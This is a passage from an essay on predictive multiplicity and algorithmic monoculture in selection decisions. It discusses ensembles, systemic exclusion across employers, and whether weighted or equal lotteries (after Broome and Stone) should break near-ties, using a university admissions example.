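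The researchers combined two, five or ten models into ensembles that gave a joint diagnosis only if every model agreed, and otherwise left the image to a human expert. To measure stability, the researchers compared pairs of same-sized ensembles on the images that both had diagnosed. For retinal scans, agreement rose from 94–96% between single models to 96–97% between ensembles of ten, depending on the design. For abdominal scans, it rose from 93–96% to 96–98%. For breast ultrasounds, however, it fell with two of the four designs, in one case from 90.0% to 87.9%.

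The ensembles' diagnoses were generally more accurate than those of single models, partly because the ensembles abstained on difficult images. Larger ensembles abstained more often. On some chest X-rays, the models consistently gave the same wrong answer.

Hospitals can use such a system because giving one patient a correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another from getting one. If the ensemble abstains on 100 images, an expert can examine all of them and give every patient the right answer, whereas a selector who sets 100 applicants aside still has to reject some of them.

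In the department, an ensemble that requires all ten models to agree would decide three of the eight cases but fill only one of the three places. High coverage can be even more misleading in a selective competition. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and an ensemble accepts 20 and rejects 900. It has decided 92% of the cases, but 30 of the 50 places are still open, with 80 people left to fill them.

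Abstention does show the institution where to spend its effort. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, an imaginary person among the 1% on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They suggest giving such people more time and expert attention, or the benefit of the doubt, which an institution can do because there are few of them. The department has a fixed number of places, so it can give its borderline candidates the expert attention but not the benefit of the doubt.

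### Choosing among equal models by a second aim

Black and colleagues see multiplicity as an opportunity as well as a problem. If many models are equally accurate, the developer can choose the one that does best on something else the institution values, such as being easy to explain or relying little on things applicants cannot change. Their main example is choosing the model with the smallest disparities between social groups. They cite the hiring company HireVue, which requires its models to give similar distributions of predictions across groups and says this has little effect on accuracy.

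The proposal also has legal consequences. Black and colleagues argued in 2022 that, under American lending law, a lender could be at risk if it did not adopt the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) later argued that organisations using algorithms for housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for such models.

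A second aim gives the institution a reason to choose one model over another. If C loses a place because the department adopted an equally accurate model with smaller disparities, the department can explain why it changed models, but it still has not shown that D is a better candidate than C. Several models may also do equally well on the second aim while selecting different people. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* cites work by Ganesh showing that extra requirements do not remove this problem for highly flexible models.

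The department should compare the models on past applicants before it runs them on current ones. If it looks at all ten lists of winners and then picks a model, it is in effect choosing between C and D by name. Black and colleagues warn that a developer could also search for a model that looks acceptable but preserves a troubling pattern of results. Even an honest search can mislead, because the model with the smallest disparity on one set of records may have done well partly by luck. In the medical study, models that were accurate on one held-back set were often less accurate on the next. The department should therefore check its choice on a further set of records.

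*Allocation Multiplicity*, the 2025 paper by Jain, Wang and colleagues, examines whether the set of equally accurate models can deliver these benefits when resources are scarce. It mainly argues that when qualified candidates outnumber places, many different selections are equally good, but the models may produce only a few of them. For example, if 20 applicants are equally qualified for three places, there are 1,140 possible groups of three, and ten models that each accept their top three can produce at most ten of these groups. In the paper's healthcare case study, the equally accurate models did not faithfully reflect the range of equally good allocations.

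The paper gives several reasons. Methods of sampling models miss part of the set, which a better search might fix. Institutions always select the people with the best scores, so a qualified person who never scores quite high enough never gets a place. Structural biases can also lead every accurate model to rate some qualified people as risky. If D and G both belong to a group that the department has admitted too rarely, it can choose a model that selects D. None of its ten models selects G, so choosing among them cannot help G, however well qualified G is. To help G, the department would have to change the features, the label or the rule that turns scores into places.

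### When to stop

Reducing the number of close cases further takes time or money. Another assessment helps only if it could change the decision, so its value depends on how likely that is and how much better the new choice would be. The department should stop when the time and money needed outweigh this expected gain.

Take C and D, competing for the last place. On present evidence, C's chance of finishing the degree is higher by m. The true difference is uncertain, with standard deviation s. The department could interview both, and the difference between their marks would have a correlation of r with the true difference. If all the uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the expected gain over simply taking C is:

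gain = rs × [ φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u)) ], with u = m/(rs)

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u, and Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of u.

Suppose C leads by 1.5 percentage points (m = 0.015), and take s to be 0.20, since people with similar records can still differ a good deal. If r is 0.5, the interviews add about 3.3 percentage points to the chance that the place goes to someone who finishes. A department that values an extra graduate at $20,000 gains about $660, so it should hold the two interviews if they cost $300. If r is only 0.2, the gain is about one point, or $190, which is less than the interviews cost.

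The value of more interviews can change after each round. If a first pair of good interviews (r = 0.5) leaves C and D exactly level, a second pair of the same quality is worth about $620. If the first pair puts C 12 points ahead, a second pair is worth only about $40, because it would rarely reverse the order. The same reasoning applies with five candidates and two places, but the department would need a simulation to calculate the gain.

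The hardest number to estimate is r. The department should use past applicants who were close to the cut-off, because an interview that separates strong candidates from weak ones may do little to separate near-equals. The department can apply the same comparison to the other ways of reducing close cases. Averaging 100 small models takes little computing time and is usually worth doing before calling anyone borderline. Waiting for the outcomes of several thousand more students would take years, too late to help with this year's applicants. The department should also consider the burden on applicants. If all five prepare for an interview, three will still be rejected.

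## When an arbitrary decision wrongs the person rejected

Suppose the department has made every improvement it can afford and then rejects D. Three of its ten equally accurate models would have given D a place, so D complains that the decision was arbitrary. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody, but that an arbitrary rule can wrong the people it shuts out when a whole field of employers or lenders applies it.

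### What the complaint could mean

People sometimes call a decision arbitrary because they could not have predicted it. Creel and Hellman accept that applicants need to plan, but doubt that this gives anyone a general right to a predictable decision. An employer who advertises certain qualifications may owe applicants a decision on those qualifications, because they relied on the advertisement when they spent time applying. This duty comes from the advertisement, and it has limits. If an employer interviews three people, realises she has misunderstood what the job requires and hires somebody with quite different strengths, she does not seem to have wronged the three.

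"Arbitrary" can also mean that no rule constrained the decision. This hardly fits a model, which applies one formula to everybody and gives the same result for the same facts. An applicant may still object that nobody can understand the formula. Creel and Hellman reply that explanations can expose reliance on race or sex, let a borrower correct a false record of bankruptcy, and show people what to improve. These are good reasons to demand explanations, but none depends on a right to a rule people can understand.

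Creel and Hellman think the most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is "unreasonable", which depends on whose purposes the decision should have served. If a lender has a duty to serve the public or the borrower, the wrong lies in breaching that duty, and calling the decision arbitrary adds nothing. If the decision should serve the lender's own purposes, it is arbitrary when the evidence suggests that the lender's method is a poor way of finding people who will repay. One mistaken rejection does not prove this, since every method makes mistakes. Even a borrower who could prove it would have to claim that the lender owes borrowers a duty to look after its own profits, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty.

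They give much the same answer to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose Jane and Joe are equally good at making widgets and a model picks only Jane. If the model applied its rule consistently, Joe's complaint must be that the rule separates people who are alike for the employer's purpose. But a rule that overlooks good widget makers is bad for the employer, so this is the complaint about inefficiency again.

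On this account, some individual rejections do wrong the person rejected, but for reasons other than arbitrariness. Racial discrimination wrongs a person even when it is profitable, and an employer who ignores published criteria may be breaking a promise.

Creel and Hellman's analysis does not fit D's case well. By their preferred test the decision was not arbitrary, because the department's model finds good students as well as any rival does. But D objects that the department had a reason to use an accurate model and no reason to use this one instead of one that favours D. Creel and Hellman come closest to answering this when they discuss lotteries. They argue that someone who loses a draw has not necessarily lost for no reason, because the selector may have chosen to draw lots for reasons of fairness. A department that used whichever model its training run produced cannot give such a reason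 for how it chose between C and D.

### Whether a selector owes every applicant a relevant reason

Other scholars are more sympathetic to D. A growing body of work on the legitimacy of automated decisions, described by Lee and colleagues, holds that an institution can hardly justify a result on substantive grounds if an equally defensible model would reverse it.

An argument for this view could start from what applicants give the selector. D disclosed a school record, wrote a statement and perhaps passed up another course, on the understanding that the department would judge the application on its merits. Losing to a stronger applicant is consistent with that understanding, but losing because the model's training began from one random number instead of another violates it, even if this happens only once and D finds a place elsewhere the next day. On this view, the department's treatment of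 D is wrong regardless of how much D lost.

Creel and Hellman would trace any such duty to the department's announcement, as they do with the employer's advertisement. Universities and research funders normally publish their criteria, so this is a large concession in their case. Creel and Hellman write mainly about employers and lenders, although they expect the argument to generalise. Public institutions may also owe the public a careful choice, a possibility Creel and Hellman leave open. An applicant to a public university therefore has a better claim to relevant reasons than someone who applies to a small firm whose manager chooses interviewees by an irrelevant trait, such as enjoying puns.

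Even so, the duty does not seem to determine whether the department should choose C or D. If the criteria are grades and motivation, and the evidence on both does not separate the applicants, choosing either one is compatible with the criteria. The department would break its word if it rejected D for something outside the criteria, skipped a feasible check that might have separated the two, or told D that C was stronger. It cannot owe D a relevant reason for preferring C when it has none. D could still ask for the same treatment as C, and Broome's theory of claims supports that demand.

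### The same rule across a whole field

In Creel and Hellman's example, the few Williams College graduates in a hiring model's training data all happen to have been terrible employees, so the model marks down everyone from Williams. A good applicant from Williams can still find work elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but if most employers use it, she will face the same mistake at most places she applies.

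They argue that exclusion from most jobs or loans is a serious harm on moral theories as different as those of Amartya Sen, who is concerned with what people are able to do and be, and John Rawls, who gives priority to the worst off. They do not defend this premise at length. A harm that serious needs a justification. If the rule serves the employers' aims, that is a weak justification, which may not be enough when the exclusion is very wide. An arbitrary rule has no justification at all. Arbitrariness therefore matters only because it removes the justification.

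The complaint is stronger when more of the field shares the rule and when the good is more important. Organizations that buy from different vendors may still reject the same people if the vendors train on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite medical systems trained disproportionately on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York. Group fairness tests may not detect the problem, since a model can pass them and still be wrong about the same individuals every time.

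*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) supports this conclusion with Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, narrow points that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. Fishkin separates a bottleneck's severity (how much it constrains people's opportunities) from its legitimacy (how well its basis for allocating them withstands criticism). A severe bottleneck often infringes equal opportunity no matter how legitimate it is, so a shared model could be objectionable even if it predicts job performance well.

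It is hard to say who commits the wrong. If ten employers each buy the same reputable product, each can reply that its own rejection was harmless. Creel and Hellman propose remedies for the field as a whole. They would have the state prevent one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, and they recommend tools that contain several accurate models and pick one at random for each decision.

### How much exclusion a shared model causes

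*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the systemic exclusion rate as the share of applicants whom no firm interviews:

systemic exclusion rate = (number of applicants whom every firm rejects) / (number of applicants)

If n firms each accept a share p of the same equally good applicants and decide independently, the expected share of applicants rejected by every firm is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the firms all use one model and the same cut-off, it is 1 − p, however many firms there are.

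In one example, 1,000 equally good applicants all apply to ten employers. Each employer interviews 25% of them and has 25 jobs to fill. If the employers decide independently, about 5.6% of the applicants (0.75 to the tenth power) get no interview.

| | One shared model | Ten independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without an interview | 750 | about 56 |
| Applicants with at least one interview | 250 | about 944 |
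| Interviews per person interviewed | 10 | 2.6 on average |
| Applicants who get a job, once all jobs are full | 250 | 250 |

The shared model gives the same 2,500 interviews to only a quarter of the applicants. In this example, there are exactly as many jobs as people with interviews, so the model also determines who gets a job, and the employers' interviews determine only who works where.

The main objection to Creel and Hellman is based on the number of jobs being the same in both columns. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, even when every firm uses the same ranking, because the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. They add that an interview without a job is often worth little. They also do not accept that only the people interviewed had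 a chance, and compare the others to a team that misses the playoffs but began the season with a chance of winning the championship.

But a shared ranking can slow hiring down. If all ten employers follow it and each make 25 offers at once, the offers go to the same 25 people, who can fill only 25 of the 250 jobs. Independent choices would spread the first offers over about 224 people. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as a small caveat. They also note that the winners benefit because they can choose the employer they like best from all the firms.

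They consider whether independent decisions are fairer because more people get some chance. They reply that applicants are not all equally deserving, and that even someone who wants chances to match merit could prefer the shared model. If two people ought to have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving them 1 and 0 comes closer than giving them 0.5 each. This reply works for A and G, whom the department's models clearly separate, but not for C and D. On the available evidence, the fair chances for C and D must be close to equal, so chances of 1 and 0 are about as wrong as they could be.

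The difference between the two systems grows when people apply repeatedly. Suppose every job lasts a year, after which all 1,000 people apply again. After five years of independent decisions, about 24% of applicants would never have had a job. With a shared model whose scores stay the same, the figure would still be 75%, although both systems would have provided 1,250 years of employment.

Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent model would respond to new credentials and recent performance, so its ranking would change. They add that separate models could also favour the same people every year if together they identified the best candidates accurately. But there is no best candidate among equally good applicants, and some of a model's inputs, such as school grades, never change. Their objection defeats the claim that a shared model must leave more people without jobs, but not the narrower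 complaint that it can repeatedly reject the same people by the same accident.

### Evidence from hiring

According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and others introduced a measure of outcome homogenisation in 2022, meaning the extent to which different systems reject the same individuals. Their results supported the hypothesis that this happens more when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model. In 2023 Toups and colleagues reported similarly uniform outcomes among systems already in use.

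The largest study of real applicants is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, which assesses people through online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The researchers counted everyone the model did not recommend as rejected, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to consider those people further.

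Of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each application had independently faced the average 41.8% risk of rejection, about 3% would have been. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and the models rejected about 20 of them (4%) every time, again well above chance. Rejections clustered partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad performance could affect every application in that period. In 42 cases, different companies also used the same model.

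The study had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so any excess rejection it found could come from real differences between applicants as well as from shared mistakes. Suppose half of all applicants have a 40% chance with each of ten employers and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance is still 25%, and the employers still decide independently given an applicant's quality. Yet about 18% of applicants would be rejected by all ten, compared with 5.6% if all applicants were equally good. Jo (2026) makes the more general point in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much excess agreement a researcher finds depends on what counts as independence and on which models and cases the researcher includes.

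Bommasani and colleagues tried to support their benchmark with an earlier experiment, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The firms' rejections matched the pattern expected if each had decided independently. But Kline and his co-authors had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead employers to agree about real applicants. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against pymetrics than it first appears.

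To find out whether rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of past applicants with 495 of its models. Everyone in the sample got a recommendation from at least 52. Few people could apply so widely, so the researchers then considered only models that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually faced. With this restriction, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

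Employers that switch to general-purpose language models may face the same problem even without sharing a vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top 25% of applicants. Around 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' decisions were independent. The rate was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, or when they all used the latest models, which firms keen on quality might well choose.

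*Monoculture or Multiplicity* found a less severe problem. It compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions, and found that the models were similar but that exclusion with no recourse was rare. The results are compatible, because the more models a person can try, the less likely it is that all of them give the same bad result. Changing a single model's instructions also produced some variety, so an employer may be able to cheaply reduce its dependence on a shared product.

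### Consistency or variety

Steps that make one institution's decisions less arbitrary can make decisions across a whole field more uniform. Averaging 100 models protects D from chance variation in a single training run. But if every department in the country adopted the same average, D would get the same answer from all of them. Gur-Arieh and Lee describe this dilemma in the title of their 2025 paper, "Consistently arbitrary or arbitrarily consistent", which *Data as a Lever* (2025) cites. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) treats deliberate variety as desirable where uniform outcomes are a greater concern than arbitrary individual decisions. Creel and Hellman would say this covers most hiring and lending, while someone who thinks every applicant deserves a relevant reason would say it covers much less.

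Variety can also improve the choice of candidates. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each. Each firm can use its own ranking or a shared one that is somewhat more accurate. In some cases each firm does better by choosing the shared ranking, whatever the other does, yet the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. This is because the second firm adds new evidence if it uses its own ranking, rather than taking the next name on a shared list that may contain a mistake.

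This advantage disappears if someone pools the evidence. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates, in which each firm's estimate of a candidate was the candidate's true quality plus a random error. Firms chose better people when each used its own ranking than when all of them used one firm's ranking. They did slightly better again when they shared a ranking based on the average of all their estimates. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is always practical, since firms would have to collect and combine everything they know. Real firms' errors also overlap more than those in the simulation.

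Institutions could use the best pooled scores to decide who is clearly in or out, then hold separate draws among the candidates those scores can't tell apart. This would keep some of the benefit of pooled scoring and some variety in who is selected.

### How a lottery differs from an accident of training

If C beats D in a draw, the department has no more reason to think C is the better student than if C had won through an accident of the model's training, though the two procedures differ in other ways.

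Before an equal draw between two people, anyone can state that each has a one in two chance. D's chance under the training process is much harder to state, because the count of three models in ten depends on how the department built its pool of models. Once the department has chosen a model, D's chance is 0, and anyone with access to the model can find that out in advance. A developer could also retrain until the model ranked a favoured applicant first. A draw can be rigged too, but witnesses can watch it, whereas a discarded training run may leave no trace.

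A department that draws lots has decided how to treat people it cannot tell apart, and it can defend or change that decision. Nobody at the department decided that the selection of C or D should depend on a random starting value. A deliberate lottery does not improve D's prospects, but it gives D somebody to hold responsible and a policy to dispute. It may also be less popular. *Systemizing Multiplicity* cites evidence that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions, even though ordinary training already contains randomness that they never see.

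An equal lottery gives C and D the same chance. If random variation in training decides between them, their chances depend on how much each person's score varies from model to model, which has little to do with merit. For example, two applicants might have scores that, averaged over many models, are both 0.01 below a cut-off. The first has a common profile, and her score has a standard deviation of 0.005 across models. The second has an unusual profile and a standard deviation of 0.05. If scores are normally distributed, the first has about a 2% chance of passing and the second about 42%. If both averages were 0.01 above the cut-off, the first would pass about 98% of the time and the second only 58%. The variation helps unusual applicants whose average is below the cut-off and hurts those whose average is above it, compared with more typical applicants who have the same average score.

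Separate draws give a rejected candidate a new chance each time. Suppose C and D are competing for the last place at each of ten departments. If every department holds its own equal draw, D has about a 0.1% chance of losing all ten. If every department uses the same model and it ranks C above D, D is certain to lose all ten.

Separate draws are essential here. If the ten departments used a single national draw, D would have a 50% chance of losing everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan note that in some school systems, every school breaks ties with the same random ranking of pupils. This gives more pupils one of their top choices than separate rankings would, but a pupil with a bad number has it at every school. If the departments trained their own models on different records, D would also have several chances, without anyone drawing lots.

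Renewal helps only the people who get into the draw. All ten of the department's models reject G. If other departments use similar models to decide who enters their own draws, G will not get into any of those draws, however often the departments hold them.

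## The fairness argument for drawing lots

Suppose the department accepts A and B, whom at least nine of its ten models select, and rejects F, G and H. One place is left for C, D and E. John Broome and the political scientist Peter Stone have both defended drawing lots in cases like this. Broome argues that people with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of it when they cannot all have it. Stone argues that a draw keeps bad reasons out of a decision when good reasons cannot settle it. If C, D and E are exactly tied, both arguments support an equal draw. If C is slightly ahead, Broome would give C slightly better odds, while Stone would give C the place.

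### Broome's theory of claims

Broome set out his theory in a 1990 paper called "Fairness". Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these "claims". A patient's need, for example, gives her a claim to treatment. If she is also a famous singer, her recovery would please thousands of fans, which is another reason to treat her but not a duty owed to her. Broome mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude as sources of claims but, as Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he never offers a complete account.

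On this theory, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts. Because fairness is purely comparative, nobody can tell whether the department treated D fairly without knowing how it treated C and E. Broome also thinks people should get what they have claims to, but he treats this as a requirement of morality in general, not of fairness. Leaving the last place empty would therefore be perfectly fair to all three applicants, although it would waste the place.

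Critics find it implausible that fairness is wholly relative. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, imagines owing Jack and Jill £50 each and burning the money instead, which treats them equally but not fairly. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, also objects to the view. The dispute matters little to a selector who will fill the place anyway.

The argument for lotteries also requires a good that can't be divided. Hooker notes that people can sometimes take turns with a good, or sell it and share the money, and a research funder could perhaps award three smaller grants. The department can't split one degree place among three applicants, so if it fills the place, two people with claims get nothing.

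A draw reduces this unfairness by giving C, D and E the same chance, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". The outcome is still unequal, so in his view a lottery is less fair than giving the place to nobody. But it is fairer than giving the place to C without a draw, which would make the procedure unequal as well as the outcome.

Fairness can also be outweighed by other considerations. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five anyway because this does so much more good. He also discusses a mission that will probably kill whoever goes on it, where one soldier has talents that make success more likely. Everyone has an equal claim to stay behind, so fairness favours a draw, but the success of the mission may matter more. A department could likewise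 accept that a draw is fair and still refuse to hold one if the loss of quality would be too great.

Broome's main evidence for his theory is that it explains the value of lotteries better than any other he knows. Hooker's simpler explanation is that equal chances are the best substitute when people have equal claims but cannot have equal outcomes. This supports the same equal draw for C, D and E, but implies nothing about unequal claims.

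### Why nearly equal claims lead to weights

Broome discusses when fairness requires a random choice in *Selecting people randomly* (1984). In one of his cases, two people are equally hungry and there is food for only one, so each should have a 50% chance of getting it. Then one of them becomes very slightly less hungry. Broome finds it implausible that this person's fair chance should drop from 50% to zero. A chance slightly below 50% seems more reasonable, and this leads him to a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim.

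He adds that if lotteries were fair only for exact ties, even the smallest difference between claims would outweigh all the fairness a lottery brings, and fairness is surely worth more than that. Piller thinks this is a good argument, but concedes it will not persuade anyone who denies that lotteries are fair when claims differ.

Giving candidates chances in proportion to the strength of their claims requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose strength is measured by the chance of finishing the degree, which is 0.64 for C and 0.62 for both D and E. Dividing each number by the total of 1.88 gives C a 34% chance of the place and the others 33% each. But the department might hold that nobody has a claim unless their chance of finishing is above 0.60, and measure strength from there. The strengths are then 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, so C gets 50% and the others 25% each, although the evidence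 about the applicants hasn't changed.

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that calculating the right weights is almost impossible and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair. Piller replies that some comparisons may be rough. An institution could then set the odds using a number chosen at random from the plausible range. Broome did not want readers to take "proportion" too precisely. This flexibility makes his theory easier to apply, but the department would still have to defend its choice of zero.

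### Stone's argument from bad reasons

In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Stone defines a lottery as a process whose outcome nobody can predict from the available information. A lottery therefore cannot respond to reasons of any kind. If a committee must choose among three applicants it rates equally, a shared school or a familiar accent may sway its members without their noticing. Drawing lots prevents such influence, a benefit Stone calls the "sanitizing effect" of lotteries. A draw also shuts out good reasons, so the committee should first use all the good reasons it has.

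The result does not show the benefit of drawing lots. Candidate C may have won the place in a draw or because a friend sat on the committee, and C enrols either way. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, therefore argues that fair treatment depends on the intentions of whoever allocates the good and is separate from a fair outcome.

This reasoning mostly rules out weighted draws. If C's application is better in some way that matters, that is a good reason to choose C, and Piller reports that Stone thinks impartiality requires giving the good to whoever has the stronger claim. If there is no such difference, the committee has no good reason to give C better odds. A weighted draw also keeps out bad reasons once the odds are fixed, but a biased committee could favour C when it sets them.

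Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, objects that many procedures keep out bad reasons without giving people equal chances. For example, a selector could draw a random date and choose the person whose birthday comes next. If C's birthday is a week before D's, C will beat D about 98% of the time, yet no prejudice has affected the choice. Henning thinks simply picking someone would often do as well. He accepts that lotteries can be useful but argues that the best defences of a moral duty to hold them fail, though he does not try to prove that no such duty exists.

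He also points out that prejudice can keep candidates out of the draw. A sexist selector is likely to underrate a woman's application, so she never reaches the draw. In the department, all ten models might underrate applicants from one kind of school, and a draw among C, D and E would not help those applicants. Al Hashmi, in *Lotteries and Immigration*, similarly doubts that the wish to avoid bias makes a lottery the ideal way to select immigrants.

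The objection about picking is weaker for large institutions than for a lone rescuer, because a university cannot easily show that its committee picked C for no reason. Following the model's order is no safer, since a lead of 0.02 may come from something like the applicant's home district. A properly run draw avoids both problems, but only for the candidates included in it.

### Whether a losing ticket is worth anything

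If D loses the draw, it is hard to see what D gained from having had a chance. Saunders argues that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Henning answers with a story about several hungry people and a single can of food. One procedure gives everyone a can opener before somebody allocates the can, and the other gives one person both the can and an opener. Under the first procedure, everyone should want an opener, but having received one would be no consolation to the people who go hungry.

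In another of his examples, a rescuer can save only one of two people. She will either toss a coin or save the person whose name she has already written down. If you are one of the two and think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's, you have no reason to hope for the coin toss. Your prospects are the same either way, so the chance the coin gives you cannot be an extra benefit.

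Piller replies that this misunderstands Broome, whose phrase about surrogate satisfaction is ambiguous. On Piller's reading, a lottery partly satisfies the demand of fairness, but not D's claim to the place. Giving C, D and E equal chances is one way of treating them equally, even if a lost chance is worth nothing to D afterwards. This answers the can-opener objection, but it does not explain why equal treatment should mean equal chances, when reading all three applications with equal care also treats them equally.

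Spiekermann (2021) argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough to give losers a good reason to accept the result. It should also be possible to tell them truthfully that they could easily have won. A draw from an urn meets this requirement, but many lotteries whose outcomes are uncertain only because people lack information do not, probably including the name on the paper.

A selection model does not pass this test so easily, because applicant D's chance was already 0 once the department had chosen its model. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro warns against treating a group's error rate as any one member's chance of error. If the model rejects 20% of good applicants from D's region, it does not follow that D had an 80% chance of acceptance. Castro adds that even if everything is determined in advance, a lottery can be fair as long as nobody loses because of something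 irrelevant, such as having no friends at the hospital allocating a kidney.

### When a much weaker claim wins

Hooker raises a different objection to weighted lotteries. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, and another person needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, a proportional lottery gives him roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. Hooker sees no reason to run even that risk. He thinks the same about desert. If you deserve something four times as much as someone else does, he thinks you should simply get it, rather than an 80% chance of it.

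Piller answers that a weighted lottery can have an unfair result even when its procedure is fair. With claims of 51 and 49, giving the good straight to the stronger claimant takes away the other person's fair chance of 49%. Holding the lottery risks only a slightly worse outcome, so the lottery is fairer overall. With claims of 90 and 10, skipping the lottery takes away only a 10% chance, while holding it risks a result that is very unfair to the stronger claimant. Broome himself recommended lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal". Piller therefore thinks the theory is compatible with Hooker's verdict about the medicine.

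The reply is convincing, but it means that a selector cannot determine from the theory alone where rough equality ends. If G had a 20% chance of finishing the degree and C a 64% chance, a proportional draw between them would give G the place 24% of the time. Whether that is too often is an ethical judgement. Wintein and Heilmann argue that theories with weighted lotteries either have limited application or are defeated by Hooker's objection, while existing theories without them run into paradoxes. They propose instead using methods of apportionment, the mathematics used to divide parliamentary seats between regions.

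Gerard Vong defends weighted lotteries on other grounds in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* (2020). He considers cases in which the good goes to groups with overlapping members. For example, a funder might have to choose between a joint project by C and D and another by D and E. D wins either way, so no lottery can give all three the same chance. Vong concludes that anyone who believes in lotteries has to accept weighted ones in such cases, and he proposes a new kind of weighted lottery. *Constrained Fairness in Distribution* raises formal difficulties with his proposal and recommends separating comparative fairness between claimants from absolute fairness.

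Vong's overlap cases do not show that stronger candidates should have better odds. In the funding example, C, D and E may have exactly equal claims, and their chances differ only because the money comes in bundles. The department can admit any one of the three, so it can give each the same chance.

### Whether applicants have claims at all

Broome's argument applies only to people with claims, and C, D and E may not have any. A doctor owes treatment to patients, but employers create jobs because they need work done, and funders award grants mainly to advance science. Most reasons for preferring one research proposal to another concern the knowledge each may produce, and the funder doesn't owe that knowledge to the applicant. If applicants have no claims, the funder has no reason of fairness to draw lots and should choose the most promising proposal, however small its lead.

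Jain and colleagues, who applied Broome's theory to machine learning in 2024, reply that merit can create a claim once there is something to allocate. The best candidate has no claim to work at a company without vacancies but may gain one when the company advertises a job. Hooker accepts desert as a source of claims, but notes that people want the most deserving candidate to get the job, not to have it shared in proportion to desert. He thinks prior agreements probably determine which rule applies. If the department has promised places in order of merit and C really is better, the promise supports C's claim to the whole place.

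The argument also depends on what applicants have a claim to, which Piller says Broome's theory leaves open. If applicants are entitled only to a careful assessment, the department has satisfied every claim before it considers a draw. A claim to the place itself is easier to defend at a public university, which exists partly for the benefit of its students, than at a research funder or a private firm.

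Even if applicants have claims, predicted grades may not measure them. In Broome's mission example, the soldier's talent is a reason to send her but does not affect anybody's claim to stay behind. Likewise, a high predicted grade may benefit the department without strengthening the applicant's claim, which may come from having met the entry requirements. All qualified applicants, perhaps including G, would then have equal claims. Fairness would favour an equal draw among them all, and the scores would be only a reason to sacrifice some of that fairness to get better students.

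Stone also often writes about equally strong claims, but keeping bad reasons out of a decision is worthwhile even when candidates have no such claims. For example, a funder that owes applicants nothing still has reason to avoid choosing which science to fund on the basis of friendship.

### From kidneys to models

Jain and colleagues reduce Broome's theory to two conditions: people with stronger claims should have better chances, and stronger claims should not completely override weaker ones. Accepting only the top-scoring applicants violates both conditions, because nobody below the cut-off has any chance, and applicants just below it fare no better than those far below. A lottery that gives all applicants equal chances violates the first condition if their claims differ in strength.

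They also argue that uncertainty in a model's scores is a reason to draw lots. When a poorly chosen label or a shortage of similar past cases leads a model to underestimate someone's claim, rejecting that person because of the score may be a kind of stereotyping. A draw gives the person a chance despite the mistake, and can reduce systemic exclusion.

They add that a draw may lose less quality than it seems to, because the scores never justified such a fine ranking. This is right when the order of the candidates is pure noise. If C's small lead contains some information, a draw does lose some quality, though perhaps only a little.

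In response to Hooker's objection, illustrated by one patient with a 99% chance of survival and another with 1%, Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery that leaves very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. They also exclude criminal justice, because a court must decide whether each accusation is true and defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals. They reject the inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a deliberate draw, because social bias can make the bad outcomes fall on the same groups.

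One of their proposals for uncertain claims gives a chance to every candidate whom at least one model places in the top k, weighted by the share of models that do so. C, D and E, whom four, three and three models select, would have chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. But the share of models doesn't measure how strong a claim is. Suppose every model scores C 0.02 above D and gives C the last place. No model selects D, so D has no chance, even though D's claim is almost as strong as C's. Broome meant his example of the two hungry people to rule this out. Another of their proposals, a draw among the candidates whose scores are closest to the cut-off, would include D.

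### Equal claims and claims nobody can tell apart

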